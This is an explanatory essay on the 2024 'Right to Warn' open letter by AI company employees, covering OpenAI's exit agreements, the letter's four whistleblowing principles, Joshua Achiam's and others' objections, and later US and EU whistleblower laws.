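# Criticisms of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by AI company employees, and the replies to them

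## What the letter asked for and why it was written

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies that develop the most capable AI models to accept four principles protecting staff who speak about the technology's risks. Critics soon objected that the letter would permit leaks, that its wording was too loose, and that its signatories had shown little need for it.

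A whistleblower is someone who learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and reports it to people who might act. Retaliation is punishment for making such a report, for example by dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of pay already earned. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids an employer to retaliate for it. Much of the argument over the letter concerns reports that the law does not protect in this way.

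### The exit agreements

The letter grew out of a dispute in May 2024 over the papers OpenAI gave to departing staff. OpenAI paid its employees partly in units of a holding company, which work roughly like shares. Once a unit vests, the employee has earned it, and at most companies leaving does not put it at risk.

OpenAI required departing employees to sign a release of claims to keep their vested equity (OpenAI, 2024). The notice gave them 60 days to sign "in order to retain such Units", but the release became void unless they signed within seven days. Under paragraph 1, OpenAI let them keep the equity in return for signing, although they already had it.

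Signers made broad promises in return. Paragraph 14 barred them from making disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date. Paragraph 10 required them to keep the agreement's terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If a signer broke either promise, paragraph 11 let OpenAI take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Signers could still give information to government agencies and obey court orders. But a former employee who thought OpenAI was careless could not safely say so to a journalist, even when relying on facts already in the newspapers, or explain why they were keeping quiet.

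In *OpenAI fallout*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reviewed the leaked correspondence and described a company lawyer who refused to extend the seven-day deadline and discouraged a departing employee from consulting an attorney. He also noted that OpenAI gave way when people pushed. Someone who drafts such contracts for a living came forward to defend OpenAI's practice as mostly standard, but told Mowshowitz that the seven-day deadline was indefensible.

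Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher forecasting AI progress, and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He also wrote there that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. He later told the New York Times that it was worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the figure at about $2 million.

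His comments drew attention to the papers, and on 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox published a report on them. Piper wrote that the agreement forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging its existence broke it (excerpted in Willison, 2024). Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded in a post that appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but wrote that OpenAI had never used it and that he "did not know this was happening". Piper's second report made his claim not to have known hard to believe. According to Business Insider, it included incorporation papers for the holding company, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman, that contained the clawback provisions.

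OpenAI backed down on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the release. It promised to drop the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and to release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had made the same promise in return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose name is on the notice that tied the units to the release, apologised for the distress.

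Kokotajlo expected to forfeit his equity when he refused, and some accounts say he did, but according to OpenAI he kept it.

It is less clear how much the retreat helped everyone else. Mowshowitz doubted that a statement of intent, without a new signed agreement, would bind the company. He also pointed to tender offers, the organised sales in which holders of OpenAI's private equity can sell it for cash. Piper had reported that when employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI threatened to shut them out of future sales instead, and OpenAI did not give up that power in its May announcement. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release, against an estimate that over 500 may have signed. The low count is weak evidence, since most people who receive such an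 email have no reason to announce it.

### What stayed in force

OpenAI withdrew a non-disparagement agreement. It did not withdraw its confidentiality agreements, and the difference matters for nearly everything that follows.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing a company, even when the criticism is true and based on public facts. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement, forbids sharing non-public information learned at work, whether or not it makes the company look bad. Someone bound only by a confidentiality agreement may say that OpenAI is reckless but may not describe the internal test result that convinced them of it.

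OpenAI's staff had promised confidentiality in a separate agreement when they joined. Paragraphs 12 and 19 of the OpenAI release both left that earlier agreement "in full force and effect", so cancelling the release would not have affected it. The duty of confidentiality also extended beyond trade secrets, the technical or business information that gives a company an edge over competitors. The release's list of proprietary information included policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices and "philosophies". It is hard to think of a safety concern that an employee could document without using something on that list.

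Kokotajlo is the clearest case because he never accepted the exit terms. But he wrote in the thread simeon_c began that he was "still not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed when he joined.

Other people in that thread disagreed about whether this was a problem. One had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements at least three times, for short visits and contract work. He thought they were reasonable and entirely normal, and objected only to non-disparagement clauses, especially secret ones. Another replied that full-time staff seemed to be under much broader terms, and that people who are unsure what a contract permits tend to say almost nothing about the company. Both can be right, because a company needs some confidentiality, but a broad duty of confidentiality will also stop people from disclosing things the company has no good reason to hide.

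### The argument of the letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* begins with risks that, according to the signatories, companies, governments and other experts had already acknowledged. These range from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. The letter then says that AI companies hold non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how good their protective measures are, and how likely different kinds of harm may be. In the signatories' view, the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, no obligation to share it with civil society, and strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

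They also doubted that special corporate structures would fix this. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, had worked on OpenAI's alignment team until that month. According to AIWI, he said publicly when he left that his faith in the company's non-profit structure had "significantly waned".

The signatories wrote that without effective government oversight, hardly anyone except the companies' own present and past staff can make them answer to the public. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the company, which may itself be the problem.

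Employees would usually turn to whistleblower law, but the signatories complained that it mostly covers illegal acts. If no law requires a company to test a model for some dangerous capability, an employee who reports that the company skipped the test may not be reporting anything illegal. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, made the same point in a story carried by the NZ Herald.

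A second gap concerns whom the employee tells. According to Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Californian law protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they go to the press or another private party. Even an employee with evidence of a plain crime could therefore lose protection by taking it to a newspaper first.

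The letter's argument depends on the absence of effective oversight, so the case for going to the public weakens as regulators gain the power to receive such reports and act on them. The signatories wrote this condition into the letter, most visibly in the fourth principle.

### The four principles

All four are commitments for companies to make. Employers would grant the "right" in the title, and the letter contains no draft law, although the group separately wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry.

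Under the first principle, a company would neither make nor enforce an agreement that prohibits disparagement "for risk-related concerns", and would not punish risk-related criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". The principle does not limit who may hear the criticism, and it requires no release of confidential information, since people can criticize a company without revealing secrets. It directly addresses the exit agreements. The word "hindering" is well chosen because it plausibly covers the threat to exclude people from share sales as well as the cancellation of their equity. OpenAI had conceded much of this twelve days earlier. AIWI notes that Anthropic also had such terms in its standard severance agreements, and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June.

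Under the second principle, a company would set up a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The public is not among the recipients. The principle has no exception for confidential information or trade secrets, which makes sense if the point is to let a competent outsider examine the evidence. "Verifiably" presumably means that staff could check the anonymity for themselves, though the signatories did not say how.

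Under the third principle, a company would "support a culture of open criticism" and allow staff to raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, as well as with the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are appropriately protected. That exception covers less than the confidentiality agreements the principle would modify. An internal discussion about whether to delay a launch is confidential but often not a trade secret, so on a literal reading the principle would let an employee talk about it openly.

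Only the fourth deals expressly with making confidential information public, and its parts come in a definite order:

1. A company will not retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed".
2. Staff, for their part, should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.
3. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, leading to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation, staff should use it first.
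4. As long as no such process exists, they "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

The last sentence covers companies that have not yet created the reporting process. Their employees may take concerns straight to the public without first raising them internally. It is unclear whether they may also disclose confidential documents, because this sentence refers to "concerns" while the first refers to "confidential information". The sentence also gives companies that dislike this arrangement an incentive to create the process, which would end it.

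People who summarised the letter often left out part of this. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, described the fourth principle as protecting employees who first use the anonymous process, which omits the case where no such process exists. AIWI's summary drops the condition that other processes must have failed. The New York Times reported that the former OpenAI employees wanted an end to non-disclosure agreements as well as non-disparagement agreements. The signatories did not ask for an end to non-disclosure agreements. The third principle keeps protection for trade secrets, and under the fourth, staff should not disclose more than they need to.

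### Who signed

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier been at Anthropic. The other six signed anonymously. They were two former OpenAI employees and all four signatories still at the company. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that current employees feared retaliation.

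The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter without signing it. Their endorsement gave it scientific standing, but they were not vouching for conditions inside either company.

The signatories had different reasons for signing. Kokotajlo had quit over OpenAI's conduct and was willing to say so. Nanda, in a statement that thezvi reproduced, wrote that he had signed "NOT because I currently have anything I want to warn about" at his current or former employer, and that he had no specific criticism of how either treated whistleblowers. He signed because he believed that any company trying to build AI with such large consequences has to earn public trust, and that a protected right to blow the whistle is an early step towards it. He also wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers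 saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin, but signatories like Nanda had none to make.

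## Whether the letter would license dangerous leaks

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the signatories they were making "a serious error" in a public thread that thezvi reproduced at length. He was alarmed that staff might publish confidential information. He did not object to protecting whistleblowers, and wrote that most professions that manage risks come to protect them somehow. He also thought it vital to discuss the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks) in public.

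### Achiam's case

Achiam wrote that disclosures from frontier AI companies can be "outright dangerous", even when well intended. Someone who is right about a risk may still add to it by publishing. The best evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon is a record of it doing so, and that record may also contain instructions for making the weapon. An engineer who thinks the company guards its models badly can prove it by describing the gap in the defences, but the description would also help a thief. Details of a training method could help a less careful rival catch up.

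Achiam also objected that the letter, as he read it, asked for a policy that would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", guided only by their own judgment. He called this "obviously crazy". Because a safety researcher sees only one part of a large company, she may be wrong about whether a danger is real or what publication will do, and a leak cannot be undone.

Achiam also argued that the letter put trust at risk. By his account, staff had always been free to worry about AGI in public, and in return they did not share confidential information. They talked constantly about "p(doom)", the probability a person gives to AI ending in catastrophe, and company leaders supported this despite many business pressures against it. "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings", he wrote, if you announce that you will scuttle their launch or attack it afterwards whenever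 you feel morally obliged to.

This argument is better than the jokes in the thread make it look. A product manager who fears a leak can leave the safety researcher out of meetings without firing anyone. Safety staff do much of their useful work in those meetings, before a launch, and one leaker could get colleagues excluded who would never leak anything.

When it announced its Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave its own reason for secrecy. It wrote that it still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and it cited the technology's "implications for U.S. national security" as grounds for forbidding current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. National security is a good reason to guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone who stole the model would need to run it, but a poor reason to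 guard the minutes of an argument about a launch date. Yet the ban in the full policy is much wider than this reason supports. OpenAI (2026) lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, "including media leaks", whether or not the information is a trade secret.

### Is it carte blanche?

The fourth principle sets conditions on disclosure, so it does not give employees carte blanche. The information must relate to risk, other processes must have failed, and staff should not release more than they need to. An employee who posted a model's training code to complain about a rushed launch would be releasing far more than necessary, even if the board had ignored her for a year.

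A weaker form of Achiam's complaint still holds, because the employee would decide for herself whether these conditions were met. Suppose she reports that a model needs another month of testing, and the board listens but launches it anyway. She may conclude that the process failed, while the directors conclude that it worked and she lost the argument. The signatories named nobody to settle such a disagreement. They also left the third principle's exception for trade secrets out of the fourth. Protection of the most dangerous material therefore depends heavily on the word "unnecessarily".

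Achiam's best evidence is the principle's last sentence, which leaves staff free to go public while no adequate process exists. OpenAI's hotline was about two months old in June 2024, and reports to it went to the company's own teams rather than to regulators or an independent organisation. The exception therefore applied to OpenAI when the letter came out. If the company had adopted the principle that week without setting up a new process, staff would not have had to try other channels first.

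Even where no reporting process exists, some limits remain. The undertaking to avoid unnecessary disclosure covers "any effort" to report. The signatories also wrote that staff should "retain" their freedom to report concerns. Staff under a confidentiality agreement had no freedom to publish internal documents, so on a literal reading the sentence protects only their freedom to state a concern. But the signatories placed it in the one principle about confidential information and began it with "However", which suggests an exception to the rule just before it. Achiam overstated what the text permits, but his concern has some basis in it.

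A conditional right to go public is also less outlandish than "obviously crazy" implies. In an appendix for staff in the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that EU whistleblower law may protect disclosure to the media in limited circumstances. These include when an earlier report brought no appropriate action within the legal time limit, when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, and when an employee reasonably believes that going to an authority would bring retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This resembles the fourth principle but is stricter, because the law sets deadlines and requires an employee's belief to be reasonable. It covers breaches of EU law, whereas the signatories were worried about risks that no law yet addressed.

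### The team that runs out of time

Jacob Hilton, a signatory who had left OpenAI, set out the case for the letter in a thread that thezvi also reproduced. He wrote that AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and that the public has no good way to tell whether the companies keep them. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities. He called it "well-drafted and thorough", but worried that, with OpenAI under great commercial pressure, the teams applying it might get too little time to do so properly and have little recourse if that happened.

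Suppose a team in 2024 needed four weeks to test a model and got only one. It could complain to its managers, who might have set the date, or use the hotline, which also reported to the company. The law probably would not have protected a report to a regulator if the company had done nothing illegal. Hilton pointed out that if someone on the team went to a newspaper, the company could fire them and sue for damages. Until shortly before he wrote, the agreements that OpenAI staff signed on joining also threatened them with the loss of vested equity if the company dismissed them for "cause", which included breach of confidentiality. Hilton gave OpenAI credit for retracting that clause.

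Achiam had said that a narrower request, "around discussions of risk without confidential material", would have been "perfectly sufficient". Under that rule, a member of the team could say, as outsiders often do, that commercial pressure tends to cut safety testing short, or that one week is too short to test any powerful model. She could not say that this model had one week, that the team had asked for four, or which tests it skipped. OpenAI could answer that it follows its framework, and the public could not tell who was right.

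She could resign, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, and say that she had lost confidence in the company. People notice when someone gives up a well-paid job, and she would not have to reveal any secrets. But the public would learn only that an insider was alarmed, not what to look at, and nobody could delay a launch or repeat a test based on that alone. Achiam's alternative protects general debate about AI risk, but in Hilton's case it would not let the team warn anyone about the specific danger it knows about.

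The facts the team needs to reveal are also fairly mundane. "The framework called for these tests, and the company launched before we finished them" contains no technical details, no security flaw and nothing a competitor could use. Achiam's argument about dangerous information and OpenAI's about national security hardly apply to it. Achiam's argument about trust does apply, since a manager will resent seeing that sentence in a newspaper as much as the theft of a file. The signatories could have met much of the objection by asking to protect only disclosures about whether a company had kept its published safety commitments. Their wording, "risk-related confidential information", covers technical details as well as testing schedules.

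The same team would have more options today. OpenAI now lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" among the concerns staff may raise, and it promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith to an outside authority, such as California's attorney general. These options weaken the case for going to a newspaper first, but they don't help if the authority is too slow to act before the launch.

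According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, defended the letter as an attempt to create a procedure for raising concerns that depend on confidential information, and to get people to use it. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI, at least, would probably not create such a procedure unless failing to do so had consequences. On this view, the freedom to go public works mainly as a threat. That answers part of Achiam's criticism, since he treated the exception as though it were the whole policy. But a threat works only if somebody might carry it out, so the risk of a harmful leak remains until the company acts.

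### Who gets invited to the meeting

Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had not signed the letter, replied to Achiam's prediction about meetings, "I don't think this has to be true." She said colleagues had sought her out for launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, even though they knew she might delay or stop the launch. They did not want to launch with a serious problem, and they trusted her "to be reasonable". She also thought it was good that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework.

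Achiam had described someone who might scuttle a launch or attack it later. Askell replied that she had been welcome as someone who might scuttle one, but she did not say that colleagues would have invited her if they thought she might take the discussion to a reporter. Her explanation slightly supports his point, because the invitations depended on trust. But it also shows that a company can want people in the room who are able to stop a launch, which Achiam's joke had made sound close to impossible. Mowshowitz went further and argued that anyone in the room who feels a moral obligation to stop a launch should try, whether or not safety is their job.

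Achiam's picture of open debate is also incomplete. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of the companies with more than a few trusted people. She listed confidentiality agreements first among the reasons, followed by informal power, which could range from being less open to joint research to making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Mowshowitz had a similar doubt, because he noticed that current OpenAI employees who spoke in public did not act as though they could voice views close to his.

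But Barnes also gave a reason for her restraint that supports Achiam's argument. She wanted a reputation for keeping agreements she had signed, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. Outside evaluators need that access as much as safety researchers need to be in the meeting, and companies could exclude both if leaking became the norm.

### Dismissal, equity and lawsuits

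Mowshowitz took a position between the two camps. In his review on thezvi, he wrote that the fourth principle was "not at all carte blanche" but still went too far. He thought the threat of publishing secrets would do a lot of damage, and he did not believe that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible. He wanted companies to carry out the first three principles in earnest, and governments to set up an authority that could receive secrets in confidence. Beyond that, he would rely on a "duty to warn, rather than a right to warn", under which an employee would follow their conscience, break the rule if things were bad enough, and accept the consequences.

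That arrangement is attractive because people who expect a penalty for leaking will think hard before they do it. But the penalty is the same whether or not they are right. It is also hardest on people with debts, families or a visa tied to the job, who may know as much as colleagues who can more easily take the risk.

His most useful suggestion was to distinguish between punishment inside the company, such as dismissal, loss of equity, and lawsuits for damages. The signatories had asked for protection from all three together. He wrote that it was "highly reasonable" to ask, at a minimum, that companies not sue or blackball employees who sound the alarm, but he did not say what should happen to their equity.

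The penalties for leaking raise different questions. A company that no longer trusts someone's discretion can hardly keep inviting them to confidential meetings, so a promise never to dismiss a leaker conflicts with Achiam's argument about trust. Taking back vested equity does nothing to restore that trust, and a lawsuit for damages could ruin the person and frighten others who hear about it. Former employees can still lose equity or be sued, but they no longer attend meetings, so Achiam's worry about invitations hardly applies to them. A promise not to use those two penalties would have protected current staff less, but it would have been much harder to call crazy. It would still have needed an exception for material that is dangerous in itself.

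### Speaking up in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, tested his own account of the company's tolerance. OpenAI had served subpoenas on Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported Calvin's accusation that OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI had asked for, among other things, his private communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode supported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a standard part of litigation and that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode.

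Commenting on a public dispute in a personal capacity, Achiam wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He had written in 2024 that disclosing confidential information was the only red line. If that were right, he should have had little to fear, because his comment disclosed nothing confidential.

Achiam's remark is good evidence of what a senior employee feared, but poor evidence of what OpenAI would have done. In 2024 he had been talking about freedom to discuss AGI risk, which is different from attacking an employer's legal tactics. thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, thought that it would be rare at any company for someone in Achiam's position to do the latter without fear, and considered a norm against publicly airing the company's internal problems reasonable. Kwon wrote that OpenAI staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation,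 and shared a message telling them they could sign a petition for an earlier California AI bill that the company opposed. Achiam was still at OpenAI in July 2026, in a different role, and nothing on record connects the change to what he had written.

Elsewhere in the thread, Achiam called the row over non-disparagement agreements OpenAI's most significant crisis to date and described Kokotajlo as "genuinely heroic" for his part in it. He took comfort from how fast the company had corrected its mistake, but the correction came after internal papers reached a reporter at Vox. Those papers revealed no dangerous capability, and few people now wish they had stayed private. The episode suggests that a flat rule against sharing confidential information would also have protected a practice that Achiam considered wrong.

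In July 2026 AI company employees signed a much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they had asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The letter did not ask any company to slow down yet. Thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the OpenAI signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Achiam also signed, and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

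This is a weak test of tolerance for criticism. The petition blamed no employer, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. The comments that some staff added under their own names are more telling. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. These comments closely fit Achiam's 2024 description of employees saying alarming things about AI in public without giving away secrets.

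Mowshowitz had also worried that companies might refuse to hire safety researchers who threaten to leak. The petition's signatory list, which akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the petition appeared, bears on this worry. It lists Ziegler as an Anthropic employee and shows that Neel Nanda, who had signed the 2024 letter while at Google DeepMind, was still at Google. Supporting the fourth principle had therefore not shut either man out of the industry, though neither is known to have leaked anything. Of the 1,134 signatories that day, 267, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names, even though the petition criticised none of their employers. Some may only have wanted to avoid publicity.

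## Whether the principles were too vague

Joshua Achiam also called the signatories' request "underdefined". That is largely right as a description of the text, since *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* does not define several of the terms that determine whether an employee keeps her job. One signatory replied that a letter of principles did not need definitions. Lawmakers have since had to write some, and their drafts show the drawbacks that more exact wording would have had.

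### Five open terms

The letter lists dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, so an employee could reasonably think that "risk-related" covers a hiring tool that gives older applicants lower scores. Her employer could reply that the letter is about catastrophes and that she has found an ordinary product fault.

"Adequate process" is the least open to interpretation of the five, because the signatories listed what the process must include. But an adequate process presumably has to do more than exist. If nobody reads a report for three months, the employee can say the process doesn't work, but the company can still point out that it has one.

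The fourth principle applies after "other processes have failed". Because "processes" is plural, a company could insist that an employee try the hotline, the board, a regulator and the outside organisation in turn. The employee might think one unanswered report was enough, especially if a launch were a week away.

The word "unnecessarily" leaves unclear how much an employee may disclose to prove a claim. The company would say that the public needs only one sentence about a failed test. The employee may conclude that only the full test report will convince anyone, because the company can deny a single sentence.

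An employee may take "appropriate independent organization" to mean a university laboratory, while the company takes it to mean a law firm that it pays and that can hire its own experts. The signatories did not say who chooses or funds the organisation.

Because nobody was named to settle such disagreements, the company would in practice decide first, by firing the employee or leaving her alone. A court might rule later, if the company's promise was legally binding.

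### Saunders's reply

Saunders answered this complaint in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. "These are principles, not laws", he wrote. They show the direction the signatories wanted laws and company policies to take, and anyone putting them into practice would have to work out more of the detail. He thought employees and the public should still be able to tell whether a company was broadly respecting them.

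He then supplied a good deal of the detail himself, by matching the principles to three kinds of information:

- Employees may voice public facts, and personal opinions that reveal nothing confidential, to anyone. This is the business of the first principle.
- Under the third principle, they may also speak publicly about confidential matters that bear on a concern, except for trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders's example is a company whose staff openly discuss how little it cares about fair decisions by its AI systems. Repeating that reveals nothing about how the technology works.
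- Trade secrets that bear on a concern may go through the anonymous channel in the second principle. They may reach the public only under the fourth, as a fallback.

Saunders defined intellectual property and trade secrets narrowly, as information about how a company's systems work that a rival could use to copy them. This definition helps employees because it excludes most test results. Its drawback is that it also excludes working methods for defeating a model's safeguards, since these would not help anyone copy the model. The third principle's exception therefore does not cover them.

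Most of his examples concern an imaginary company called AICorp. It behaves well if it sends anonymous concerns simultaneously to every board member, a relevant regulator and a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers. It behaves badly if its hotline leads to a single board member who can identify the caller and keep embarrassing reports quiet. It should encourage staff to post about their safety work "warts and all", and should not quietly reprimand those who post something negative. Employees misbehave if they fill in the whistleblower form with unrelated technical secrets in the hope that they will leak, or use the monthly posts to complain about a manager.

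In the most useful example, which also features Eve, AICorp's policy gives the company 30 days to say how it will address a concern. Eve reports through the anonymous process, hears nothing for 30 days, and only then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. In the matching example of what not to do, she ignores the process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

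These examples clarify some of the undefined terms. A risk-related concern is any argument that a system is causing or could cause harm, however minor, so the biased hiring tool counts. The independent organisation must have no incentive from the company to play problems down, and must keep what it learns confidential. This rules out the company's own law firm, though Saunders did not say who would choose the organisation instead. An adequate process must make reports truly anonymous and send them to several recipients at once.

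The example only partly defines "failed". Its 30-day period covers a company that does not reply, but the company sets that period and could have chosen six months. It could also reply on day 29 with a bland promise to look into the matter. Saunders added that companies should avoid punishing an employee who goes public claiming that the process has failed. Taken literally, this lets the employee decide whether it has failed, and he did not say that her claim must be reasonable. Eve keeps what she shares "to a minimum", which only rephrases "unnecessarily".

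His reply works well for the first two principles, because a company can scrap a non-disparagement agreement or open a reporting channel without knowing exactly what counts as a "risk". It works much less well for the fourth. An employee who is about to call a reporter needs to know beforehand whether she will keep her job. The public may later judge whether her employer was broadly respecting a principle, but that does little to reassure her.

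### The federal bill

In May 2025 the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress. The bill would forbid retaliation against people who report AI-related breaches of federal law. It would also protect people who report that a company failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. Under a separate category, it would protect people who report security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

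This answers the signatories' complaint that whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that federal employees already have similar protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that courts have not taken the phrase to require a catastrophe. The word "specific" still narrows the protection, and Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would probably not cover reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee who argues that the next generation of models might escape human control has a risk-related concern by Saunders's definition, but she may not have a specific danger to report.

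The bill also has vague terms, and reasonable people will disagree about what it means to "appropriately respond" to a danger. But it protects a whistleblower who reasonably believes she is describing a violation, even if she is wrong. If her employer punishes her, she can complain to the Department of Labor. If the department has not ruled within 180 days, she can go to federal court and ask for a jury. If she wins, she gets her job back and twice her lost pay, plus damages. She keeps these rights even if she has signed a contract waiving them.

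In the letter there is no such standard of belief and nobody to apply it, which is a bigger gap than any missing definition.

The bill is much stricter about who may hear the report. It lists regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or act. It leaves out journalists, watchdog groups and the kind of independent organisation the signatories wanted. Bullock and Arnold think the limit is sensible because an overly broad law might let disgruntled staff give technical secrets to competitors.

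The bill covers current employees, former employees and independent contractors. AIWI, which supports the bill, notes that the list of protected people "stops there". *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes changes in five areas, including who is covered and the reporting channels.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added them. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment on 24 June as number 6115, "ordered to lie on the table", a status that lets senators call it up later. As far as public records show, neither the bill nor the amendment had become law by early December 2026. Bills still pending when this Congress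 ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### California's threshold

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is much more specific than the letter's principles about which safety warnings it protects. Under the text that the policy database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a protected safety warning must concern a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

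This protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the phrase could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

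Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version that covered contractors, and the San Francisco Public Press traced the narrowing to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, argued for a balance, saying that if too many people qualify, more will use the protection unfairly, and that companies had a real interest in their trade secrets. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

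SB 53 covers dangers that a company's activities "pose", and an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in them, not proof. The Public Press therefore overstated the law's limits when it reported that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, the law protects employees only after harm has occurred. Its comparison table leaves out even that exception. A risk of 49 deaths would fall below the law's threshold, and LawAI makes the better objection that people who cannot calculate whether a new risk crosses it will keep quiet.

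SB 53 partly meets the second principle. Large developers must offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter, but they don't have to send the reports to an independent organisation.

### The European conditions

The EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states carry out through national law, is the only one of these laws with express rules for going to the public. OpenAI's appendix for European staff lists the main conditions. Except in urgent cases, a worker who has reported internally must also report to an authority before going public. Companies and authorities each have up to three months to give feedback, though authorities can take up to six in justified cases.

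The Directive also gives judges a test for "unnecessarily". A whistleblower who follows its rules does not break a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

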